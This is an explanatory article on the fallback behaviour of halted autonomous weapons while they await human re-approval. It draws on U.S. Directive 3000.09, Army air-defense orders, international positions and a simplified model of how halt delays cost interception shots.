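# What an Autonomous Weapon Should Do While It Waits for Human Re-Approval

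## What is a fallback, and why does a halted weapon need one?

An autonomous weapon, once a person has switched it on, can select and attack targets without further human input. The US Navy has carried one on its ships since 1980 to shoot down missiles and aircraft at close range, and drone makers now sell weapons with similar abilities. Crews can stop many of these weapons, and whoever stops one will often want to check again before letting it continue, which takes time. The fallback is what the weapon does during that time. It needs one because it still has ammunition and a position, may have shots in flight, and, if it is an aircraft, is still moving and using up fuel.

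A hypothetical warship in a narrow sea faces drones and missiles arriving faster than its crew can deal with them one by one, so an operator has switched its defenses, a gun and some short-range missiles, to automatic mode. *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Horowitz, 2025) describes a similar real system, the US Navy's Phalanx, a large Gatling gun that a person normally controls directly but that an operator can switch to automatic when there are more threats than a human can follow. On the hypothetical ship, the system shoots at a track (an object the ship's sensors are following) that was moving slowly and climbing, which is odd for a missile. The officer on watch suspects a mistake and stops the system. An interceptor, a missile the system launched at a different track a moment earlier, is still in the air. Three more tracks are approaching, and the nearest will reach the ship in about a minute.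 The captain has to decide whether automatic mode may resume.

The officer's order is a *halt*, an order or automatic trigger that suspends a weapon's authority to start new engagements. The captain's decision is *re-approval*, which determines whether the weapon may continue in full, in part, or not at all. The time between the halt and that decision is the *pending period*, and the *fallback* is what designers and crew have set the weapon to do during it. The fallback may restore a narrow part of the authority that the halt suspended, such as permission to shoot at something diving on the ship.

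### Three kinds of weapon

The U.S. Department of Defense, in *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), sorts weapons by who selects the target. An *autonomous* weapon system, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. An *operator-supervised* autonomous system does the same but is designed to let a person end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. A *semi-autonomous* system engages only the individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected, though it may track those targets, time the shot or steer itself in at the end. A specific target group can be a particular formation of enemy tanks but not a particular model of tank.

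Journalists and officials often use other terms for these distinctions, and the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) matches them to the definitions. Semi-autonomous weapons have a human "in the loop", operator-supervised weapons have a human "on the loop", and fully autonomous weapons leave the human "out of the loop". The categories depend on what the operator does, not on how sophisticated the machine is, so one machine can move between them, as Phalanx does when its operator turns on the automatic mode. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives the example of the Altius, a drone from the American company Anduril. It can run a whole mission by itself, but Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator made the final choice to engage or abort.

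A halt can cause the same kind of change. Suppose the officer's halt stops the ship's defense from choosing targets but still lets the crew fire at tracks they pick themselves. During the pending period, the operator-supervised weapon becomes a semi-autonomous one, and the crew must again handle threats one at a time, which had become too much for them.

The American wording may change, since the White House in 2026 instructed the Pentagon to review and update the directive within 90 days. No treaty defines autonomous weapons. The Congressional Research Service reported in March 2026 that there was no agreed international definition, but on 4 September 2026 a UN group of governmental experts adopted a characterization by consensus, which EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) examines. The characterization covers a combination of weapons and technology that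 can identify, select and engage a target, with loss of life as the result, without intervention by a human operating the system. Read literally, that seems to leave out a defense that can hit only uncrewed missiles and drones, which the American definition includes. The text is a compromise, and Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) criticizes the final version for dropping references to predictability and reliability. In November 2026, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026), governments gave themselves two years to develop an international instrument but did not agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty.

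### Why stopping is an action

Unlike most machinery, weapons often cannot be made safe just by stopping them. A factory press that loses power, for example, stands still and hurts nobody.

A weapon that defends something leaves it undefended when it stops. If the weapon on the imagined ship stops completely for one minute, the crew has no automatic defense against the nearest track. Whether that matters depends on the time budget, the seconds left before the last moment at which a shot can still work. Aircraft have a different problem because they keep flying without instructions. Unless someone has specified what a drone should do, its flight software determines whether it continues to its next waypoint, circles, or comes down somewhere when the battery runs out.

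Weapons already in flight are the hardest to halt. A halt order can reach the launcher, but it reaches the missile only if the missile has a working link and some way to obey. Horowitz imagines a near-future air-to-air missile that switches on its own seeker after launch and that nobody can overrule after that. Just Security notes that earlier versions of the Switchblade 600, an American munition that can circle before it dives on a target, could keep pursuing a selected target after losing their data connection. The useful time to halt weapons like these is before launch.

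The U.S. Department of Defense has rejected the general argument that avoiding mistaken fire justifies a weapon that never engages. Its directive defines an unintended engagement as force against people or objects that commanders did not mean to target. Designers must make such engagements less likely and less harmful, but this "does not mean achieving the lowest possible level of risk by never engaging targets". The Department also requires a weapon that cannot finish an engagement within its intended limits to end it or get further input from an operator. That requirement does not specify what the weapon should do about everything else while the operator decides.

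### The five options

A halted weapon can hold fire, fire only in self-defense, loiter, return or abort.

| Fallback | What the weapon may still do | Shots already in flight | Can a person reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold fire | Search, track and aim, but start no new shot | A separate choice: let them run, or divert or destroy them if the hardware allows | Yes, at once, but a missed chance to intercept does not come back |
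| Self-defense only | Fire at whatever is attacking it, or attacking what it has orders to protect | Shots at attackers run on; shots at anything else need their own rule | The order, yes; a shot once fired, usually not |
| Loiter | Stay in a set area and keep watching | They run on, unless the loitering weapon is itself the shot | Yes, while fuel or battery lasts |
| Return | Travel to a recovery point | They run on unless someone also aborts them | Partly: it can turn back if it has the fuel, but the target may have moved |
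| Abort | Nothing more against this target | The weapon diverts, disarms or destroys them where it can | No, if the munition destroys itself; otherwise a new attack needs a new approval |

Some of these fallbacks can be combined, because holding fire and self-defense only are rules about shooting, while loitering and returning are rules about movement. A drone can loiter while holding fire, or fly home with permission to defend itself on the way. The ship's gun doesn't move on its own, so it needs only a shooting rule. Unlike holding fire, aborting ends an attack already under way, including anything already launched. On the imagined ship, the officer could hold fire and let the airborne interceptor continue, because nothing about its target was strange. Or she could hold fire and destroy the interceptor, if it has a self-destruct command, because the same software chose both targets.

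### What a fallback has to specify

Designers and commanders have to choose four settings as well as one of the five options, because the option alone doesn't specify what the weapon will do or let its crew know what to expect.

A fallback should first specify the permitted actions, in more detail than "hold fire" gives. It should establish whether the weapon may keep its radar on and its gun pointed, and whether it must break off an attack it has begun or only avoid starting another. The U.S. Department of Defense made that last distinction in the 2012 version of its directive, since replaced. Semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms that lost communications could not select and engage targets that an authorized operator had not already selected. That rule did not, by itself, stop a weapon from continuing to attack the target it had been given.

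The halt and its fallback also need a scope, which can be one track, one sector of the sky, one weapon or the whole force. The right scope depends on why something went wrong. If the ship's system misread a single strange object, a fallback for tracks of that type may be enough, and the rest of the defense can keep working. If the fault is in the software that classifies tracks, every launcher running that software has it too, so halting one gun solves little. Even "one weapon" is hard to define in a network of sensors, analytical software and launchers. According to EJIL: Talk!, the parts that find a target, confirm it and fire can change from one engagement to the next. Halting one launcher may therefore leave a faulty sensor feeding others.

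A fallback's duration is how long it lasts before something must change. The limit can be a set time or an event, such as the nearest track coming within a certain distance or a drone's battery falling to the charge it needs to get home. The ship's fallback is measured in seconds, while a drone over open sea may have an hour.

A request for re-approval may go unanswered because the captain is out of reach or busy, or because an enemy is jamming the link to a commander ashore. Somebody has to decide in advance whether the weapon will then stay in its fallback, move to a stricter or looser one, or resume in full. Resuming in full makes the halt only a delay, while holding fire indefinitely gives an enemy a reason to jam the link.

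The officer's full fallback on the imagined ship might forbid fire at slow, climbing tracks and allow fire at anything else only in self-defense. It would cover only that ship's gun and missiles, and it would stay unchanged until the captain answers, or indefinitely if she does not.

### Graded fallbacks

A fallback is *graded* when the weapon moves between options as the threat and the delay change. The ship's defense could begin by holding fire, since the captain may answer in ten seconds and no track has to be shot at before then. If one track gets so close that waiting longer would lose the last chance to hit it, the weapon switches to self-defense against that track only. If the track turns away, the weapon goes back to holding fire. A drone could simply loiter until it has just enough fuel to get home, then return.

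A fallback triggered by the level of threat lets the ship wait for re-approval until the delay becomes dangerous. But the system has to measure that danger, and a measurement error may have caused the halt. If the system has just mistaken a harmless aircraft for a missile, letting the same classifier decide when a threat is serious enough to fire on could repeat the error. Rules based on speed, heading and distance depend less on the classifier, but they don't remove the problem, because harmless aircraft also fly toward ships.

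Grading the fallback also makes the weapon harder to test and monitor. The U.S. Department of Defense requires controls that clearly show operators what the system will do and what they must do, and every extra step adds to what they must read within seconds. Once a weapon has passed its initial operational test, each new operating state needs further testing as the Pentagon's chief tester directs, and a change in how the weapon moves between states may require a new operational test of the whole system. A fallback with two steps is therefore easier to test and remember than one with six.

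### What the weapon is there to protect

The best fallback depends heavily on whether the weapon protects people, protects only itself or is carrying out an attack. American policy already separates these cases when deciding which autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials before development and again before fielding. Operator-supervised weapons that defend occupied bases or crewed ships and vehicles do not need that approval if they fire only at equipment and are there to stop very fast or very numerous attacks. A separate exemption, added in the policy's 2023 revision, covers operator-supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles, again against equipment only. The analyst Zachary Kallenborn told Breaking Defense that this change made it easier to develop an armed robot dog. Autonomous weapons that use lethal force in an attack generally have no exemption.

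The exemptions concern paperwork and do not settle what a halted weapon should do, but the reasons for distinguishing the cases apply here too. When a weapon protects people, holding fire for too long can kill them, so there is a strong case for allowing some defensive fire while re-approval is pending. When an uncrewed vehicle protects only itself, the worst result of holding fire is usually the loss of a machine, while a wrong shot can still kill someone. Holding fire or leaving is therefore the sensible default, unless people depend on the vehicle, for example because it is screening a convoy.

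Halting an attack usually loses an opportunity, and the commander can often try again. An exception is a strike on a launcher that is about to fire at friendly troops, because that attack serves as a defense. Delay also weakens the original approval. Just Security describes a brigade that sends a drone swarm against a particular tank formation spotted 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks scatter before the swarm arrives. It is unclear whether the approval still covers a search for the individual tanks. A halt on the way would add to those 20 minutes, and a commander who re-approved the strike based on the old information would be approving an attack on a formation that no longer existed.

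## What do military orders and policy already say a halted weapon should do?

American policy requires a weapon that cannot finish an attack as planned to stop or ask its operator, but it contains little guidance on what the weapon should do until the operator answers. Army air defense doctrine is more detailed. Its orders and standing restrictions limit what a unit may shoot at, and some also determine what happens to missiles already in the air. But the Army wrote them for crews working in crowded airspace, and they don't cover some of the problems that arise when someone stops a machine because it may be faulty.

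### The stop-or-ask rule

The main American requirement is in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023). A weapon must complete each engagement within a timeframe, a geographic area and other constraints that match the intentions of its commander and operator. If it can't, it must terminate the engagement or obtain more input from the operator before continuing. Suppose a commander sends an armed drone to destroy a mobile radar within 30 minutes, inside a box ten kilometers wide. If the radar drives out of the box or the 30 minutes run out, the drone has to give up the attack or get a person to change the limits before it continues.

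This rule covers all autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, including defensive systems like the imagined ship's, which do not need approval from senior officials. For weapons that do need it, the officials must verify before formal development that the design follows the rule. Their checklist before fielding does not repeat this requirement, but covers test results, training, and whether the controls include clear procedures for turning functions on and off.

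The Department of Defense's original directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), limited only the time an engagement could take. It would not have stopped the drone from chasing the radar out of the box if it finished within half an hour, although the commander's own orders might have. The 2012 rule also required a weapon only to "seek" more input, while the current one requires it to "obtain" input. A weapon that sends a request and gets no reply has sought input but not obtained it, so the current wording, read literally, bars it from continuing the same attack. The drafters may not have intended much by the change, but it matters for any weapon with an unreliable link.

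The Department loosened its wording in another respect. The 2012 directive required testing and training to ensure that weapons would behave this way, while the 2023 version requires testing and training to provide "sufficient confidence" that they will. Human Rights Watch (2023) concluded that the new directive did not radically change the earlier policy and was an inadequate response to the risks of autonomous weapons.

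### What the rule leaves open

The stop-or-ask rule applies when a weapon cannot complete a particular engagement within its limits. It does not cover a person's decision to halt a weapon, for which the officer on the imagined ship would rely on other parts of the directive. Operators of a supervised weapon must be able to intervene and terminate engagements, and the controls must include clear procedures for activating and deactivating "system functions". The Department's ethical principles for AI also require that people can disengage or deactivate a deployed system that behaves in unintended ways.

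Because the procedures concern functions, designers could let a crew switch off automatic target selection while tracking and manual firing continue. The Department does not require this separation. A single switch that shuts everything down would seem to comply too, although the system would then stop defending the ship.

While a weapon waits for input, the rule forbids only continuing the engagement in question. A drone may circle, land or fly home, and a gun may keep tracking the target or turn away from it. The rule is less clear for a missile in flight. Letting it hit the target seems to continue the engagement, but some missiles cannot receive orders after launch, and the Department does not address that case.

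The rule sets no time limit after which an unanswered request leads to termination, so a drone could circle until its battery ran low and still comply.

The rule does not cover new attackers. If a drone dives on the ship while the system waits for re-approval, shooting at it is a new engagement, which the system may be able to complete within its limits. A design that stops all automatic fire when one engagement goes wrong therefore complies, and so does one that suspends only that engagement and keeps firing at other targets. The second design makes sense if the target has left the permitted area, but it is dangerous if the software misclassified the target, because it may misclassify the next one too.

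The Department leaves such details to the military services, which must develop doctrine, tactics and training for their autonomous weapons. Commanders must use the weapons consistently with that material. Fallbacks would belong there.

### Lost communications

The 2012 directive barred semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms from selecting new targets after losing communications, but the 2023 version has no such rule. Its glossary lists degraded communications and jamming among the causes of failure, and it requires designers to minimize the probability and consequences of failures. Designers must therefore plan for a lost link, but the directive does not specify whether the weapon should return, circle or continue to the target that a person selected.

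The change probably affects approvals less than it first appears. Under the 2012 directive, a drone designed to choose its own targets after losing its link fell outside the ordinary approval route and needed permission from senior officials. It would generally still need that permission under the 2023 directive, because a semi-autonomous weapon is exempt from that review only if it has no mode intended to work autonomously. But the 2023 directive no longer includes a clear design instruction that engineers could test a weapon against.

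The definition of a supervised weapon covers weapons designed so that an operator can intervene, so a weapon still meets it when its link is down and nobody can stop it. This matters most for the exemption from senior review that covers supervised weapons defending uncrewed vehicles, whose operators usually work through a radio link. The Department does not specify whether such a weapon must stop selecting targets when the link fails.

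### The revision ordered in 2026

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued on 5 June, gave the Secretary of War, as the administration calls the Secretary of Defense, 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and ordered annual reviews afterwards. Just Security described the update as pending on 24 July, and although the deadline has passed, no revised text appears to have been published since. The Pentagon may have issued one without publicity, and the memorandum also provides for a classified annex. The 2023 wording is therefore the latest public version of the stop-or-ask rule, and it is unclear whether the update will change it.

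The memorandum requires AI systems for national security to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed". A halt is one kind of corrective action, but the memorandum sets no requirement for what should follow it.

The White House also instructed agencies to ensure that no company or adversary can disable, degrade or prevent the use of an AI system that the armed forces depend on. Under this instruction, a supplier that found a serious fault in its targeting software could warn the military but should not be able to switch the software off itself. The halt would have to come from within the chain of command, which makes it more important for commanders to have a fallback ready.

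*Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, argues that the update should treat the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike as its own weapon system. The duty to stop or ask would then apply to that software, which may direct many launchers, as well as to each drone or missile. Congress may also add requirements. A Senate panel approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons in the summer of 2026, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

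The Pentagon has been slow to carry out some of its existing commitments. Directive 3000.09 requires AI in weapons to be consistent with the Department's Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) reports that the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found 29 of the 64 efforts in that plan incomplete in April 2026. GAO also surveyed officials working on ten military AI projects. Three of the ten did not know whether anyone would monitor their projects continuously after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*. The ten are a small sample of more than 300 projects and include tools that are not weapons. Still, people need monitoring to notice when a system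 is misbehaving and halt it.

### Orders that air defenders already use

The military doctrine closest to a set of fallbacks is in FM 3-01, the U.S. Army's (2020) air and missile defense manual. It describes two relevant kinds of control. *Fire control orders* direct or stop fire case by case, usually against a particular target. *Weapons control statuses* are standing rules on what units may shoot at, and a senior air defense commander declares them for a particular area and time.

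| Order or status | What the unit may do | Missiles already in flight |
|---|---|---|
| Hold fire | Nothing more; this is an emergency order to stop firing | The unit must prevent them from intercepting, if technically possible |
| Cease engagement, or cease fire | Keep tracking the target, but stop the firing sequence against it | They continue to intercept |
| Engage hold | Keep operating in automatic mode, but without automatic fire at the specified target | They continue to intercept |
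| Cover | Track the target and report that it is ready to fire | Not specified |
| Weapons hold | Fire only in self-defense or on the order of proper higher authority | Not specified |
| Weapons tight | Fire only at targets identified as hostile | Not specified |
| Weapons free | Fire at anything not positively identified as friendly | Not specified |

The orders have different purposes, so they treat missiles in flight differently. Commanders use *hold fire* mainly to protect friendly aircraft or avoid hitting neutral ones, so a missile already in flight is the most urgent problem. They normally use *cease engagement* to prevent two units from shooting at the same target, so the first missile should continue. *Engage hold*, which exists only for the Patriot and THAAD missile defense systems, mainly prevents a redundant second engagement during the first.

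Hold fire is therefore the only suitable order when someone doubts that the target is an enemy. If an officer realized that a track was an airliner and ordered "cease engagement", the order would prevent another launch but let the missile already in flight continue. Hold fire works only if the missile can receive and obey the order.

The terms are also easy to confuse. The Army's "hold fire" order covers missiles already in flight, while holding fire as a fallback leaves them as a separate choice. "Weapons hold" still permits self-defense, and "engage hold" stops fire on one target while the system keeps shooting at others. If a display showed only "hold" after a halt, a trained crew could take it to mean any of these.

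*Cover* is the least restrictive way of waiting for an answer about a specific target. The unit gets into position to engage and reports to its headquarters that it is tracking the target and ready. Army units use it for targets that another unit is already engaging or that are not yet a significant threat. It would also suit a halted weapon whose operator expects a quick answer, because the weapon could fire almost as soon as approval arrived. However, a misunderstanding or software fault could more easily make the weapon fire than if it were switched off.

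### Using the statuses as a fallback

The three statuses differ in how much they restrict firing. On the imagined ship, under weapons free, the crew could shoot at the slow, climbing track that caused the halt unless they had positively identified it as a friend. Under weapons tight, the normal setting, the track would first have to meet the criteria for a hostile object, which can include appearing to be in an attack posture or failing to give a friendly identification code. Under weapons hold, which is almost the same as the self-defense-only fallback, the crew could fire only if the track was attacking or higher authority ordered the shot.

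How much to restrict firing depends on what went wrong. If the officer stopped the system because it was misidentifying objects, moving from weapons free to weapons tight helps little when the same software classifies targets as hostile. Weapons hold depends less on identification, though someone still has to judge what counts as an attack.

Weapons control statuses already let a commander set two things a fallback needs, scope and duration. A commander can apply a status to a weapon system, a volume of airspace or a type of aircraft. An area commander who distrusted one kind of automatic gun could put those guns on weapons hold and leave fighters and missile units on weapons tight, so the rest of the defense would keep working.

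The manual does not link statuses such as weapons hold to machine faults. When an operator halts an automatic system, its status does not change to weapons hold by default, or change back afterwards. Someone with the right authority has to declare the change, and the crew needs a rule for the seconds before that happens.

Self-defense applies under every weapons control status. The Army requires commanders to take whatever action is necessary to protect their forces against air or missile attack, and all rules of engagement include the right to do so. A crew under weapons hold can therefore always fire back at an attacker. But the duty is the commander's, and a commander who wanted a halted machine to keep defending the unit while it waits for re-approval would have to authorize that in advance.

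The Army already delegates authority to fire some short-range weapons to the lowest level in advance, through rules of engagement, orders and the current status. These weapons, such as the Avenger missile launcher and the C-RAM guns that shoot down rockets and mortar shells, face threats that arrive too quickly for a request to pass up the chain of command. The same reasoning would apply to re-approval. If a threat will hit in 15 seconds and the commander needs 40 seconds to answer, a weapon that must wait for the answer cannot fire in time.

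### What silence means

An engage hold order stops a system from firing by itself, so it makes sense only in automatic mode, where the system can fire if the operator does nothing. In semi-automatic mode, a person has to start each engagement, so doing nothing already prevents the shot.

Operators can be silent because they agree, are busy with another target, have not noticed the alert, or have been injured. If the silence is unintended, the likely result in automatic mode is a shot that nobody would have approved, and in semi-automatic mode an incoming missile that nobody tried to stop. Switching from automatic to semi-automatic is a simple fallback, but on the imagined ship it would return every target to an overloaded crew.

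The Army has separate settings that determine whether a unit may fire when its headquarters is silent. Under *centralized control*, a higher headquarters must authorize each engagement, so the unit may not fire if headquarters is silent. Under *decentralized control*, headquarters monitors the unit and intervenes by exception, for example to prevent fire at a friendly aircraft, so the unit may proceed if headquarters is silent. A semi-automatic system under centralized control fires only if headquarters authorizes the shot and the crew acts, while an automatic system under decentralized control fires if neither does anything.

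Whoever re-approves the weapon therefore has to specify which settings to restore. A captain who tells her crew to "resume" after a halt may mean that automatic mode can start again, or only that the crew can engage targets themselves. If headquarters moved the unit to centralized control because of the halt, her approval alone may not be enough.

American planners may make action without explicit approval more common. In April 2026 the Pentagon approved new joint targeting doctrine, which it has not published. The doctrine describes a future move from humans starting actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to Bloomberg's account in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The passage is in a chapter on the future of targeting, and a Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational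 decisions. But such a change would extend the automatic default from missile defense to attacks, so a person would have to interrupt a strike to prevent it. What the system does after the interruption would then matter much more than it does when every strike starts with a human decision.

### When a crew loses all communications

An Army air defense unit that loses contact with its headquarters keeps fighting. It first tries the other methods in its communications plan, which lists primary, alternate, contingency and emergency options. If it has lost voice, data link and text chat with its higher headquarters, it begins what the Army calls *autonomous operations*. The term refers to a crewed unit acting alone, not to autonomous weapons. The unit's commander takes full responsibility for engagements, following the existing rules of engagement, the weapons control status and any earlier directives.

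What a battery (a unit with its own launchers) may do after losing contact therefore depends heavily on the last status it received. A battery that was on weapons hold may fire only in self-defense, because no order to fire can reach it from higher authority. A battery on weapons free may keep shooting at anything it has not positively identified as friendly, even if headquarters has since imposed a stricter status but the message didn't get through. A unit under centralized control ordinarily needs permission for each shot, but once it loses contact, its commander can decide alone.

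This arrangement gives an enemy less reason to jam a battery's radios, but an isolated crew is more likely to hit friendly aircraft. Normally, the highest headquarters that can manage the fight has the authority to identify unknown aircraft, and units share tracks over data links. A battery that is cut off has to identify aircraft using its own sensors and whatever it last knew about friendly flights.

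The Army accepts that risk on the assumption that a commander is present. The manual makes the commander responsible for the unit's "actions or inactions", which covers holding fire as well as firing. An uncrewed launcher that loses its link keeps the last status it received but has no commander to interpret it, notice that the situation has changed, or answer for the result. Applying the Army's rule to such a launcher would let old instructions authorize new shots indefinitely. The 2012 lost-link rule in Directive 3000.09 instead barred new targets.

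The two approaches are compatible if the choice between them depends on whether a responsible person is still with the weapon. If the imagined ship loses contact with its fleet, the captain is aboard and can still approve or refuse. If a remote gun guarding an empty pier loses contact, nobody is there to decide, and the case for letting it continue under its last instructions is much weaker. A remote gun that protects a barracks is harder to decide, because people depend on it but may have no way to control it.

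### What governments and the Red Cross ask for

Other governments and international bodies have focused on human responsibility and the ability to switch weapons off. According to a comparison in The Cove, a professional education site of the Australian Army, Britain requires "appropriate human oversight", and NATO's principles call for appropriate levels of judgment and care and for clear human responsibility. These phrases help determine who must answer a request for re-approval, but they don't specify what the weapon should do while it waits.

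NATO's principles also include an ability to disengage or deactivate systems that behave in unintended ways. Under the non-binding Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023 and more than fifty states have endorsed, states should have safeguards against failures, such as the ability to disengage or deactivate a deployed system. Like the similar American ethical principle in Directive 3000.09, this provision covers the decision to stop a system but not the period afterwards.

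Complete deactivation would leave a crewed ship without that defense. Disengagement is broader and could include breaking off one attack while continuing to defend the ship, but the declaration does not specify this.

The International Committee of the Red Cross went further in its 2021 position on autonomous weapons, recommending bans on those that target people and those whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand or predict. For other autonomous weapons, it proposed limits on targets, duration, area and scale, along with human supervision that allows timely intervention and deactivation. It did not specify a fallback either, but a limit on duration solves part of the problem. If a person authorizes a weapon for 20 minutes and nobody renews the authorization, it expires without anyone sending an order, even if the link is lost or a request goes unanswered.

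In 2023, the UN expert group on autonomous weapons similarly recommended that states, where necessary, limit the types of target and the duration, geographic scope and scale of a weapon's operation. The group's September 2026 characterization does not cover how a halted weapon should behave. There is no mandate yet to negotiate a binding treaty, so for now any binding rule on fallbacks will have to come from national policy, military doctrine and commanders' orders.

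## What does holding fire cost in air and missile defense?

Anyone who writes a rule for halted weapons has to decide how long a defense can wait. An incoming missile keeps flying while the captain decides, so what a ship loses by holding fire depends mainly on how early it detects the missile and how fast the missile is moving. A ship that waits 15 seconds may lose almost none of its shots at a slow missile but half of its shots at a fast one.

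### How much warning a ship gets

A sea-skimming missile flies a few meters above the water, and the curve of the Earth hides it from a ship's radar until it is fairly close. The distance at which it comes into view is the radar horizon. With heights in meters, the horizon in kilometers is about

4.12 × (√radar height + √missile height)

The 4.12 comes from the formula for the line-of-sight distance from a height h, √(2Rh), where R is the radius of the Earth. Engineers use a radius one third larger than the real one because the atmosphere bends radar waves slightly downward. RF Essentials' *Radar Horizon Calculation for Low-Altitude Detection* applies the formula to a radar 30 meters up and a missile at 5 meters and gets a radar horizon of 31.8 km.

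If the radar on the imagined ship is 20 meters above the sea and the missile flies at 5 meters, the radar horizon is 4.12 × (√20 + √5), or about 27.6 km. A missile at 300 meters per second, a little below the speed of sound, covers that distance in 92 seconds. A supersonic missile at 800 meters per second takes 35 seconds. Defencyclopedia's *How to Shoot Down Anti-Ship Missiles* (2014), a blog post, gives similar times of 60 to 120 seconds for subsonic missiles and 20 to 40 for supersonic ones.

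These figures are times to impact. The time available is a little shorter because an interceptor must launch early enough to meet the missile at a safe distance from the ship.

A radar may also fail to detect the missile until it is well inside the horizon. *Radar Detection of Low-Altitude Targets in a Maritime Environment* (Anderson, 1993), a US Navy laboratory report, modeled a radar about 25 meters above the water looking for a small target at 5 meters. The horizon was nearly 30 km away, but the predicted detection range was only 13.5 km in a standard atmosphere. It fell to 7.5 km when a 16-meter layer of moist air over the sea changed the path of the radar waves. Experiments off San Diego confirmed the general effect, although the measured ranges did not always match the predictions. A missile flying at 800 meters per second covers 7.5 km in about 9 seconds, though a large warship's radar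 should detect it farther away than the modest one modeled here.

Crews also lose time passing information to each other. In 1987 an Iraqi aircraft fired a missile at the USS Stark, an American frigate in the Persian Gulf, from 22.5 nautical miles away. The crew had two minutes, according to a timeline on the naval history site Station HYPO. A lookout saw the launch but took the missile for a distant object on the surface. He later reported an incoming missile, but nobody passed the report to the officer directing the ship's weapons. With a minute left, that officer gave permission to put the Phalanx gun on standby, and the missile hit the ship before the gun fired. Nobody had ordered a halt, and any halt would have had to fit into the time the crew had left.

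### How a halt uses up shots

The supersonic case shows the effect of a halt that takes up part of the time budget. In this example, the ship needs 10 seconds from detection to its first launch, the reaction time that Boord and Hoffman's *Missile Defense Problem* uses in its examples. The interceptor flies at a constant 900 meters per second, and the crew needs 5 seconds after each attempt to see whether it worked. These numbers are simplified and do not describe any particular weapon.

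Without a halt, the ship launches an interceptor when the missile is 19.6 km away. The two approach each other at 1,700 meters per second and meet after 11.5 seconds, about 10 km from the ship. If the interceptor misses, the crew knows 5 seconds later, when the missile is 6.4 km away. The ship launches again, and the second interceptor meets the missile 3.4 km out, which leaves no time for a third attempt.

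Suppose the officer halts the system just as it is ready to launch, and the captain's approval arrives 15 seconds later. The missile is then 7.6 km away, and the interceptor meets it 4 km from the ship. If the interceptor misses, the missile will be about 50 meters away by the time the crew can see that, so the ship has only one shot. If the halt lasts 25 seconds, the ship has no shot, because the missile reaches it half a second before the interceptor could launch.

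If each shot has probability p of destroying a missile, the chance that the missile survives k shots is (1 − p)^k. *Missile detection and destruction robot using detection algorithm* (2024) recommends this formula for attacks on slow, undefended targets, so it is only a rough guide here. With an assumed 70% chance of success per shot, the share of missiles that get through, called *leakage*, is 30% after one shot at each missile and 9% after two.

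| Halt | Shots at each missile | Leakage | Expected hits from ten missiles | Chance that at least one of ten hits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 9% | 0.9 | 61% |
| 15 seconds | 1 | 30% | 3 | 97% |
| 25 seconds | 0 | 100% | 10 | 100% |

The U.S. Army gives leakage below 10% as an example of a design goal for a defense. The imagined ship barely meets that goal without a halt, but after a 15-second wait its leakage is three times the limit.

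As a halt lengthens, the ship loses its two shots one at a time. In this model, the ship can still take both shots after any halt shorter than 15 seconds, but the longer the halt, the closer the second interception is to the ship. Very close interceptions are dangerous because debris can still hit the ship, as Ousborne warned in *Ship Self-Defense Against Air Threats* (1993). If the crew insists on hitting the missile at least 1 km out, a halt of more than about 11 seconds leaves time for only one shot, and a halt of more than about 22 seconds leaves time for none. A countdown to the loss of the next shot would therefore be more useful to the captain than a countdown to impact.

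Under the same assumptions, a defender can take six successive shots at the subsonic missile without a halt and five after a 25-second halt. A one-minute halt still leaves three shots and a leakage of 2.7%. If the nearest track on the imagined ship's display is subsonic and a minute away, the captain can take half a minute to decide and still have several chances to shoot it down.

A ship that has lost its second shot can instead launch two interceptors almost together. The Army calls this a *salvo* and uses it when there is too little time to check the result between shots. If the two interceptors succeed or fail independently, leakage after the 15-second halt returns to 9%. But against ten missiles the ship uses 20 interceptors instead of an average of 13, leaving fewer for any second raid.

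### What the simple model leaves out

The calculation for ten missiles assumes that the ship can engage all of them at once. Ousborne noted that many frigates, destroyers and amphibious ships had a limited number of fire control channels, the equipment that guides interceptors to their targets. Suppose the ship has two channels, and each stays busy until the crew has checked the result of its shot. Without a halt, the ship can fire four shots, and about seven of the ten missiles get through. After a 15-second halt it can fire two, and between eight and nine get through. The halt lets through fewer additional missiles than the table suggests because the raid would have overwhelmed the defense even without it.

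The outcome is different if the missiles arrive one after another. *Multi-ship cooperative air defense model based on queuing theory* (2022) treats incoming missiles as a queue waiting to be engaged by the ships' fire units. A missile gets through if its time within range runs out before a fire unit deals with it. During a halt, the queue grows because missiles keep arriving and none are engaged. If a missile arrives every 5 seconds, a 15-second halt leaves the crew with three extra missiles, and this backlog can delay the response to missiles that come into view after the halt has ended.

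The leakage formula also assumes that misses are independent. If the first interceptor misses because the missile is jamming it, the second will probably miss for the same reason. A second shot would then add little, and the ship would lose less by waiting. Late detection makes waiting more dangerous because it leaves less time for a halt. The model also leaves out decoys, jamming by the ship, evasive maneuvers and the ship's gun.

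### Other threats

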